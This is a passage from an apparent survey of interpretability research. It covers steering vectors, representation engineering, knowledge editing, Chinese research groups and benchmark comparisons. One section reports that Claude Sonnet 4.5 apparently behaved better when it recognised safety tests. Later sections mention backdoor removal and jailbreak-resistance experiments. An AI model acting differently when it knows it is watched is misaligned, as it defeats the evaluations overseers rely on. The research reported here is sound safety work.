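In steering, researchers add a vector of their own to a model's activations while it is writing, to change what it writes. Activation patching, by contrast, copies a value from one run of a model into another. Saphra and Wiegreffe think steering was clearly influenced by older word-vector arithmetic. Steering is also central to the paper that Belinkov accused in 2023 of ignoring earlier research, so his complaint can serve as a test case.

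### Arithmetic on word vectors

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that a relation between words often corresponds to a roughly constant difference between their vectors. The standard example is

"king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen"

If "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 2) and "king" is (4, 1), subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (4, 3), and the answer is the word whose vector is nearest to that. The usual test excludes the three words in the question. This makes the method look better than it is, because the nearest vector is often that of "king" itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall two other early criticisms, that some interesting properties of word vectors were unrelated to how models behaved and that word frequency heavily influenced the geometry.

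Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same geometry in 2016 to delete a concept. Their word vectors, learned from news articles, completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The team took the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and used principal component analysis to find the main direction the differences share. They then removed this gender direction *g*, which has length 1, from words that should be neutral:

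w' = w − (w · g) × g

If *g* is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector *w* for "programmer" is (2, 1), then *w* · *g* is 2.0 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), whose component along *g* is zero. Other directions may still carry information about gender. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly deleted directions from BERT's activations because of the same problem.

### Three ways to find a steering vector

Steering uses addition instead of deletion:

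h' = h + a × v

Here *h* is the activations at one layer and token, *v* is the steering vector and *a* is its strength. Suppose a model has read "The desserts were" and its activations are (−1, 1). The model writes "tasty" next if the first number is positive and "bland" if it is negative. If *v* is (4, 3) and *a* is 0.5, the new activations are (1, 2.5), and the model writes "tasty". A strength of 0.1 gives (−0.6, 1.3), so the model still writes "bland". A strength of 5 gives (19, 16), which is far from anything the model normally computes, so the text may stop making sense. The vector also changes the second number, which might control something unrelated to sentiment.

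Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found *v* by optimisation, keeping the weights of a small GPT-2 model fixed and adjusting one vector of 768 numbers until adding it made the model produce a chosen sentence. In the middle layers, this reproduced their test sentences perfectly. By their estimate, the vector takes up more memory than 128 words of text, so it could simply have stored the sentence. To check this, they tried random strings of tokens, much as Hewitt and Liang had used random tags. The method recovered these strings less well, so the vectors must partly rely on what the model has learned about language.

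To change sentiment, Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it to the vector for a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. When they steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5, and "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2.0.

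Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did without optimisation. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and used the difference between the two sets of activations:

v = (activations for "Love") − (activations for "Hate")

The researchers multiplied this vector by a strength and added it near the start of a new prompt. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector it wrote a declaration of love. The researchers chose this output as the best of three attempts. A count of topic words is better evidence. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, over 90% of outputs mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.

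Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned this into a general programme for reading concepts from a model's activations and controlling them. They collected activations for pairs of texts that differ in the concept, usually 5 to 128 examples, and applied principal component analysis to the differences. The first component is the "reading vector". Researchers can measure activations along it, as with a probe, or add it to the activations to steer the model. Zou's team also removed directions with the formula Bolukbasi's team had used on word vectors.

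A reading vector is the same for every input, so Zou and colleagues also tried "contrast vectors". The model processes each input under two opposing prompts, and the difference becomes *v*. Contrast vectors worked much better but required extra computation every time. To avoid this extra computation, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model's weights to imitate the effect.

### Different aims, different tests

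Subramani and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, were trying to control the text a model generates, a standard problem in NLP. They tested their method with the field's usual measures of sentiment and sentence similarity. It did about as well as some models built for changing sentiment, but clearly worse than others.

Turner and colleagues had closer ties to the safety community, including MATS. They hoped steering would bring out abilities that prompts could not, and speculated that it might change a model's mix of goals. But the tests in their later revision are conventional NLP benchmarks. One asks the model to continue a negative film review in a positive tone. Steering raised the success rate from 44.5% to 56.4% for OPT, a Meta model, and from 41.7% to 66.9% for Llama 3. It also more than doubled the text's perplexity under another language model, a sign of less fluent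 writing.

The revision claims the best result so far for changing text from negative to positive, but this is true only on Llama 3. On OPT, a competing method, PREADD, did better, succeeding 62.4% of the time, although its text was far less fluent. For changing positive text to negative on OPT, the older method FUDGE succeeded 53.2% of the time, against 43.2% for steering, with almost the same loss of fluency. The main advantages of steering are therefore that it takes little compute and needs only two short prompts.

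Zou and colleagues chose subjects that matter for safety, including honesty, bias and the pursuit of power. Zou later explained this choice in a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (2024), arguing that research on small models and constrained settings had so far done little to help people monitor and control AI systems.

One of their best-controlled experiments is about memorisation. A Llama 2 model completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. The researchers found a direction that separates the openings of well-known books from imitations. Subtracting it cut the figure to 37.9%, while the model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell by only one percentage point. A vector with the same numbers in random order left the figure at 87.4%. However, adding the direction also lowered the figure slightly, to 84.5%, so the direction doesn't simply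 control how much the model recites from memory.

The closest link to Bolukbasi's work is an experiment on bias by Zou and colleagues. When a Llama 2 model wrote imaginary cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 60% of the patients were Black women. Subtracting a bias direction reduced this to 13%. It also cut the share of female patients from 97% to 55%, although the direction was learned from racial stereotypes. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents different kinds of bias together. Another possible explanation is that the vector makes the model less likely to mention any stereotype, and the two are hard to separate.

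### Checking Belinkov's objection

Belinkov's post, as Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce it, doesn't give the paper's title, but its description of work "at representation level" fits *Representation Engineering*. It doesn't list the missing research either. These are some likely candidates:

| Earlier work | What it had done | Do Zou and colleagues cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mikolov, 2013 | Expressed relations as differences between word vectors | Yes |
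| Bolukbasi, 2016 | Found a gender direction from paired differences and deleted it | Yes, but for the bias rather than the method |
| Giulianelli, 2018 | Used a probe to adjust activations and improve predictions | No |
| Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Tested whether probes merely memorise | No |
| Elazar, 2020 | Deleted probed directions and measured the effect | Only in a revision |
| Subramani and colleagues | Added vectors to change sentiment | No |
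| Turner and colleagues | Took a steering vector from two prompts | Yes |

The first version also left out Belinkov's own survey of probing. A later version cites it and presents the paper as building on work that includes Elazar's. These changes may have been a response to the criticism.

The paper discusses earlier work, but its introduction gives a misleading impression of it. Zou and colleagues contrast circuits with a view from neuroscience that explains thought through patterns across whole populations of neurons, and state that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". NLP researchers had been studying such patterns for years, and the paper's own literature review mentions word vectors and probes. Belinkov's complaint is fair when applied to that claim and to the missing controls for probes.

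Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a related point about baselines in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*. He wrote that an ordinary linear probe would probably read concepts about as well as the method in the Representation Engineering paper. As far as he could tell, it did in the paper's one comparison, though he thought a single experiment was weak evidence and that a probe might need more examples.

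Paired differences, deletion and addition were older techniques, and Zou and colleagues' work was new mostly in its breadth. They applied one procedure to many abstract concepts, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and often used the same direction for both reading and control. Their contrast vectors and trained add-on also went beyond Turner and colleagues' method.

Researchers outside AI safety also left out relevant citations. Subramani and colleagues use the phrase "vector arithmetic" in their abstract but cite neither Mikolov nor Bolukbasi. The revised paper by Turner and colleagues gives a fuller history, crediting Subramani and colleagues with the term "steering vector", discussing Mikolov's work, and pointing to earlier research that made faces in generated images smile.

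Later surveys disagree about how new the approach is. Bereska and Gavves put representation engineering in the same category as probing, while *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a novel paradigm". In practice, the communities now overlap. Nina Rimsky, who had posted steering experiments on the Alignment Forum in 2023, published a method with Turner and others at ACL's main conference in 2024. *SteerVLM* (2025), which steers models that handle both images and text, cites that paper alongside Turner's and Subramani's.

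### Reliability and use in safety tests

A fixed vector shifts every input by the same amount, but some inputs need a larger shift than others. In the dessert example, the vector adds 2 to the first number, which is enough for a text that starts at −1 but not for one that starts at −3. An average success rate can hide such failures. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a steering vector varied widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours it moved many of them in the wrong direction.

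Side effects are another concern. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector hardly changed a model's answers to general-knowledge questions, but they did not test reasoning. Zou and colleagues used steering to make a chat model more sensitive to harmful requests. Under an automated attack, the model refused 81% of these requests, up from 16%. However, it also followed fewer harmless requests on ordinary prompts, 86% instead of 94%. They then tried pushing each input further in the direction it already leaned, so that the vector would affect harmful and harmless requests differently. With this method, the model refused 83% of harmful requests under attack and followed 88% of harmless requests on ordinary prompts.

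Such results are hard to compare across papers. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a lack of standard applications and measures, and notes that researchers usually design a method for either understanding or control. Prompting, an obvious baseline, beat steering in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. Researchers are also still changing the form of the intervention. *Angular Steering* (2025), for example, rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them.

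Steering can help developers test a model's safety even if it doesn't outperform prompting in general. A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test, and telling it that the situation is real may only make it more suspicious. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognising tests while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them.

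Adding any vector could change the model's behaviour by disturbing its computation, so a test like this needs random vectors of the same size as a control. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises the test, or the vector may have missed part of how the model represents being tested. Checking whether a newly trained probe can still detect the representation after steering would help to tell these explanations apart.

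## Interpretability research in China

Researchers at Chinese institutions work on most of the methods described so far, but their groups have very different outside ties. The best-known paper, on "knowledge neurons", came out of a Peking University student's internship at Microsoft Research. A group at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou edits facts in language models and works with a laboratory in Singapore. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team in Shanghai extends methods from Anthropic.

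Some teams span several places, such as Chen, Zhu and colleagues in Xi'an, Hong Kong and Singapore. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, they studied why circuit searches miss components that can stand in for each other, such as the backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They describe these components as inputs to an OR gate.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, asked where BERT stores facts such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They started from Mor Geva's view of the feed-forward layers as a memory and looked for the neurons that express a given fact:

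1. They wrote several prompts for the fact with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __".
2. For each prompt, they scored every feed-forward neuron on how much it contributes to the probability of "Dublin".
3. They kept the neurons that scored above 20% of that prompt's highest score.
4. Of these, they kept the neurons that most of the prompts had in common, since a neuron that responds to a particular wording should drop out when the wording changes.

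The score comes from integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing credit for an output:

score = *w* × (average slope of the probability as the neuron's value rises from 0 to *w*)

Here *w* is the neuron's normal value. If *w* is 2.0 and each unit adds 0.1 to the probability of "Dublin" on average, the score is 0.2. When only one neuron changes, as in Dai and colleagues' formula, the score is how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

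They found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. This average is weak evidence about BERT, because they adjusted the cut-off in step 4 until the average was between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared only 0.09.

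Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively. The result for zeroing is partly expected, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures the effect of setting them to zero. Doubling is a more independent test, and so is an experiment with texts from the web. In that experiment, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject.

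Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in BERT. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' outgoing weights and added eight times the new answer's embedding. BERT then gave a different answer in 48.5% of cases and the intended one in 34.4%. When they edited random neurons instead, the figures were 4.7% and zero. They presented this as a proof of concept.

### ROME and the dispute over location

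ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, is the closest Western counterpart. It treats a feed-forward layer's second weight matrix as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first average the layer's neuron activations at the end of "The Space Needle" over 50 random openings, which gives the key. They then search for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they change the matrix so that the key produces this new value. In its simplest form, the effect on any other key is

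new output = old output + overlap × (new value − old value)

where the old value is what the Space Needle's key used to produce. If that key is (0.6, 0.8), a subject whose key is (0.8, −0.6) has an overlap of zero and keeps its old output. A subject with the key (1, 0) has an overlap of 0.6 and receives 60% of the change. ROME also adjusts the overlap using activations on Wikipedia text, so that an edit interferes less with what the layer already stores.

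Meng and colleagues compared ROME with knowledge neurons on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. Their overall score combines success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases and whether facts about similar subjects stayed unchanged. ROME scored 89.2, knowledge neurons 35.6 and the unedited model 30.5. The gap is too large to dismiss, but Dai's team had developed knowledge neurons on BERT, which fills in blanks, and had not claimed that the method gave precise control.

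The two projects also had different funders. Chinese state research programmes supported Dai and two of the co-authors, while an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported Meng, Bau and Belinkov. Academics developed ROME, but with AI safety funding.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a successful edit does not confirm that researchers have found where a model stores a fact. Using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well the editing method ROME worked there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

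These percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they appear. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The more important result is that ROME could edit facts in the early and middle layers even when tracing placed them elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also largest on average. Both findings can be true, because tracing and editing success may peak in the same layers on average even if tracing doesn't show where to edit a particular fact.

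The same objection applies to the knowledge neuron edits. They show that changing these neurons can change an answer, but not that the fact is stored only there.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues questioned whether the neurons hold facts at all. Working mainly in Toronto, they applied Dai's method to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". They found one BERT neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. Suppression reversed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons store patterns in how words occur together, and called the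 knowledge neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification".

Grammar can be traced to a few neurons, but this doesn't show that facts can't be. Niu and colleagues' tests of ROME are stronger evidence against calling the stored patterns knowledge. After they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they edited it to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still described Rome as the capital of Italy. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME changes a fact in only one direction and that changing the other direction needs a second edit, but this limitation doesn't explain the toothache result.

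### From neurons to circuits in Hangzhou

Zhejiang University's group had raised similar doubts in 2023, when Yunzhi Yao and colleagues tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers about what follows from that fact. For example, if an edit changes the university a person attended, the model should also change its answer about the city where that person studied. According to Niu and colleagues, edits passed this test about half the time, while they passed a test using simple paraphrases 90% of the time.

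In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for all the components that work together to recall a fact, instead of a single storage site. They treated GPT-2 medium as a network of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. They set each connection to zero in turn and kept it only if the log-probability of the correct answer fell by more than a threshold. For this they used Automated Circuit Discovery and TransformerLens, two tools from the safety community.

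The circuits contained less than 10% of the model's connections. They put the correct answer among the top ten tokens for 73% of the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the whole model. On new facts, the averages were 47% for the circuits, 44% for the whole model and zero for random circuits of the same size.

The results behind these averages varied widely by kind of knowledge. On new questions about countries' languages, the circuit scored 75% and the whole model 16%. On questions about the colour inside a fruit, the circuit scored 13% and the model 93%. Yao and colleagues suggest that a circuit may do better because removing other components removes noise. But any difference from the model's answers makes a circuit less faithful to the model, even when the circuit is right and the model is wrong. The comparison with random circuits shows that the selected connections matter,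 but not that they reproduce what the model normally does.

In these circuits, the editing method ROME adds the new answer mainly at the edited layer, and heads in later layers then move it to the end of the prompt. Ordinary retraining on the new fact writes the answer into the model more directly. When a model makes up an answer, the circuit may lack an effective head for moving the fact, or the head may select the wrong information.

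*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes a study of how knowledge circuits change as training continues. It also describes CaKE, an editing method that uses circuits to help a model reason with an edited fact. The paper then uses knowledge circuits to study errors in which one piece of knowledge masks another.

Zhejiang's EasyEdit software has also made editing methods easier to apply. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, runs ROME at EasyEdit's default layer and skips causal tracing. Skipping it is sensible given Hase's results, but people can now use ROME without learning anything about where a model stores what they are changing.

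### Sparse features in Shanghai

The OpenMOSS team is much closer to Anthropic in method. Its *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 256 sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They cover four positions in each of the model's 32 layers and come in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, for a total of about 21 million. Anthropic's 34 million features came from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that outsiders can't inspect. The closest equivalent to *Llama Scope* was Google's Gemma Scope, which covered every layer of two open models.

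He and colleagues wanted to save other researchers from training the same autoencoders. They also changed the TopK design, which keeps only the *K* largest coefficients. Suppose *K* is two and three features have coefficients of 5, 4 and 3. TopK drops the 3, but would keep a 3 in a text where the other two were weaker. After training, the team therefore replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, so whether a feature is active no longer depends on the other features' coefficients.

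They describe where the ideas came from more fully than Cunningham and colleagues did a year earlier. They credit Arora's work on word senses alongside Anthropic's on superposition, and mention Mikolov's word vectors and Olshausen's sparse coding of images.

In 2025 the team turned to attention. Researchers at Anthropic had suggested that attention heads have a superposition problem of their own, in which one head does several jobs and one job is spread over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for attention called Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction:

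*z* = sum over *j* of a(i,j) × (reading direction · list at *j*)

update at *i* = *z* × writing direction

As in an ordinary head, a(i,j) is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. But *z* is a single number, so researchers can study a Lorsa head much as they study a feature, by collecting the texts where *z* is highest. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace a layer's 12 original ones, and only 64 are active at each token.

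One Lorsa head continues repeated phrases that contain "you", and two of the original heads share its work almost equally. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team found heads that handle arithmetic. For "36+62=", one head is active when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when that number ends in 4, 5 or 6, and another when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

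In 24 comparisons using automated descriptions, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher than sparse autoencoder features six times and significantly lower three times, with no significant difference in the other 15. This supports the team's claim that the two are about equally easy to interpret, though Heap and colleagues' random networks also scored well on this kind of test. Lorsa uses eight times as many parameters as the attention layers it replaces and, as a copy, may work differently from the original. The arithmetic example is more persuasive than the averages because it includes a precise prediction of which numbers will activate each head.

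By February 2026 the team had combined Lorsa with transcoders. This addressed a gap in Anthropic's circuit graphs, which hold the attention weights fixed and so can't show why a head attended to a particular token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build graphs with the combined method for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and see which pairs of features made a head attend to a token.

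Some of this work ran parallel to Western research instead of following it. *Llama Scope* credits transcoders both to Xuyang Ge and colleagues at Fudan and to Dunefsky and colleagues. Both groups used them to find circuits in 2024. That year, Fudan researchers and a Western team led by Connor Kissane also each reported features that several attention heads produce together. These papers came out close together, so the duplication differs from the kind that drew complaints in 2023, which involved work that had been available for years.

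The OpenMOSS team's software, *Llamascopium*, has mixed origins. Its developers credit a MATS project with inspiring much of its design, and they support Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei as well as more common hardware.

Companies also do interpretability research. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* provides 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven versions of its Qwen models and presents the features as tools for developing models.

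### Interactions between words

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University take an approach based on game theory. They mask parts of an input, measure the output each time, and work out the effect of each combination of words. For a set of words *S*,

effect of *S* = sum over every subset *T* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × (output when only *T* is visible)

where |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is. It gives 0 when it sees neither word of "not good", 3 when it sees only "good", −1 when it sees only "not", and −2 when it sees both. The effect of the pair is −2 − 3 + 1 + 0 = −4. This is the part of the score that neither word produces alone. The economist John Harsanyi used the same quantity in 1963 to divide the gains from cooperation among players.

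Adding up the effects of all visible combinations reproduces the model's output exactly, however the input is masked. Here, 3 − 1 − 4 gives the −2 for the full phrase. But this is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, including a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that the effects describe something the model learned. It doesn't simplify anything either, because ten words have 1,024 combinations, each with its own effect.

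The important claim is that most of the effects are close to zero. In a 2023 paper on sparse concepts, Jie Ren, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small number of combinations explain most of a trained network's output. Zhang's group later proved that the effects must be sparse under certain conditions, one of which is that the network becomes more confident on average as it sees more of the input. How well language models meet these conditions has to be tested empirically, and the result may depend on what the researchers put in place of a masked word.

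This theory needs only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't count as mechanistic even in the broad technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. Its strength is that it doesn't assume that features are directions. However, two networks that compute the same function in different ways will have identical effects, so the method can't identify which attention head or neuron is responsible.

### Research aimed at safety

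More recent papers apply interpretability directly to safety. *Safe-SAIL* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features for specific kinds of harmful content. *SafeSeek* (2026) looks for "safety circuits", the parts of a model responsible for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It criticises earlier methods for finding scattered components instead of a complete circuit, and uses optimisation to select parts of the model at several levels of detail.

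The second stage of SafeSeek retrains only the circuit's parameters. It aims to remove backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and to keep a model safe while developers train it to be more helpful. Hase and colleagues' findings suggest retraining other parts of the same size as a control. If that works equally well, the method may still be useful, but its success would not show that it had found the mechanism behind the behaviour.

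Interest in backdoors partly reflects what "AI safety" means in Chinese. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) explains that one Chinese term covers both safety (protection from harm caused by AI systems) and security (protection of those systems from attack). Concordia is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows research in China.

### How much research there is

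Concordia collected papers on the safety of advanced AI, written with substantial Chinese involvement, from April 2023 to May 2024. The number rose from about six a month to nearly 15 a month in the last six months. Alignment was the most popular subject, and Concordia described research on the interpretability of frontier models as "relatively lacking". Its few examples include a Peking University study that used linear probes to read a model's representations of other people's beliefs.

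The collection included only papers on frontier models, mainly large ones, and Concordia acknowledged that interpretability looks small partly because much of it uses smaller models. This rule would exclude Dai's work on BERT and Yao's on GPT-2. The count also ends before *Llama Scope* and everything OpenMOSS has published since. The count is good evidence that few Chinese groups were studying the internals of the largest models in early 2024, but it is a poor measure of Chinese interpretability research as a whole.

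Another figure is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single search that a reader described in a comment on an online article about AI safety in China. The reader searched the Map of Science, a database from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that uses citations to group papers into clusters. The reader listed mechanistic interpretability among the safety clusters in which Chinese institutions contribute less than 10% of papers, and explainability among those in which they contribute more. Because the clusters depend on citations, papers on knowledge editing could easily fall into a different cluster from papers that cite Anthropic.

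Concordia also identified 11 key research groups, each with at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more of the papers. Most are at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. The others include teams at ByteDance and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The list includes no obvious equivalent of the independent safety organisations, such as Redwood Research, that shaped Western mechanistic interpretability.

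The split between NLP and safety describes China poorly, possibly because university researchers have the usual reasons to publish at conferences. OpenMOSS, for example, is part of Fudan's computer science school, uses methods from the safety community and publishes at the main machine learning conferences. Its members didn't have to leave academia or join a forum to do this work.

### Citations in both directions

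One paper from each line of research shows how differently these groups connect to earlier work:

| Paper | Where it appeared | Stated aim | Earlier work it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, on knowledge neurons | ACL 2022 | Find out how transformers store facts | Geva's memory account, NLP studies of attention, integrated gradients; none of the Circuits articles |
| He and colleagues, on Lorsa | ICLR 2026 | Split attention into parts that people can understand | Mostly Anthropic's work on circuits and superposition, plus the team's own |
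| Ren, Zhang and colleagues, on sparse concepts | CVPR 2023, a computer vision conference | Show that concepts emerge in trained networks | Game theory, especially Harsanyi |
| *SafeSeek* | Preprint, March 2026 | Find and change the circuits behind safe behaviour | Recent methods for locating safety components |

In the other direction, Western researchers know about knowledge neurons. Meng's team used the method as a baseline, Hase's discussed it, and Niu's devoted most of a paper to it. Much of this attention is critical, but it suggests that these researchers consider the work relevant. Western users can also find OpenMOSS's autoencoders on Neuronpedia, which lists them beside those from OpenAI, Stanford and Goodfire. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites two of OpenMOSS's papers.

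These examples don't show how often Western researchers overlook relevant Chinese work, and there appears to be no published count. One could adapt the ratio of actual to expected citations proposed earlier, replacing the two communities with institutions in China and elsewhere. This would first require deciding how to classify papers with ties to both sides, such as Dai's. That paper is among the most discussed on how models store facts, so counting it as Chinese would make China look better connected to Western research. Leaving out such joint work would make the groups look more separate than they are.

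## Experiments that compare the methods directly

To find out which methods work better, researchers have to run them on the same task and score them the same way. Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts did this for grammar in *CausalGym* (2024), which measures how well each method finds the parts of a model's activations that control its linguistic behaviour. Distributed alignment search performed very well, but it trains the directions it swaps, so it can learn a task on its own. To make the comparison fairer, they also adapted control tasks from probing.

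Larger comparisons followed in 2025, and most of them drew people or money from both communities.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and methods that work on activations. Most of the team, including Jurafsky and Potts, were at Stanford. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work, and the team thanks Neel Nanda for suggestions on choosing SAE features.

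AxBench takes 500 concepts from the automatic labels on the features of Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs, and tests two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 72 texts that contain it, written by another language model, and 72 that don't. The detection test adds harder cases, in which an ambiguous word appears in a sense other than the concept's.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while each method tries to bring the concept into the answer. A language model then gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

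score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
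|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that adds a few weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Reading vector from representation engineering | 0.712 | 0.127 |
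| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods, so a direction that detects a concept well may be useless for controlling it. The probe also detected concepts much better than the reading vector, as Ryan Greenblatt had expected. However, Wu and colleagues paired texts at random to compute the reading vector, while Zou and colleagues had used pairs that differ in the concept, so the test may underestimate the method Zou and colleagues used.

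The two SAE rows suggest that bad feature labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance at detection. When the team used labelled texts to pick the feature, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so a method could do well on this test without finding anything in the model beyond what is obvious from the text. Picking features this way did not improve steering.

The paper's subtitle slightly overstates how well the "simple baselines" did. Among the simple steering vectors, only the difference of means beat the SAE, on 58.7% of concepts (counting ties as half), and both were far behind prompting. Prompting also gained most from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.71 to 1.07. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, came close to prompting in one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but never in the larger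 one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels contributed to the SAEs' poor results. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version of Gemma without instruction training, because no others were available.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the labels directly. They matched Gemma Scope features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature is active in many posts tagged "baseball" and few others, "baseball" becomes its label. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, SAE steering scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

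Jørgensen and Hansen give good evidence that some SAE features steer well. Their result doesn't overturn the AxBench ranking, because they selected the best-matched features and compared them with a LoRA score from a different set of concepts. Their concepts also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

### Sparse autoencoders as probes

If each SAE feature stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few features should need less data and be less likely to be misled by accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Three of the team were at MIT, including Max Tegmark, and two, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were at Google DeepMind. They ran the main tests on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the most important ones on Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs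 from Fudan's Llama Scope.

Their SAE probe is a linear probe fitted to the features whose average activation differs most between "yes" and "no" texts, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines are five standard classifiers, from logistic regression to small neural networks, that use the model's activations directly.

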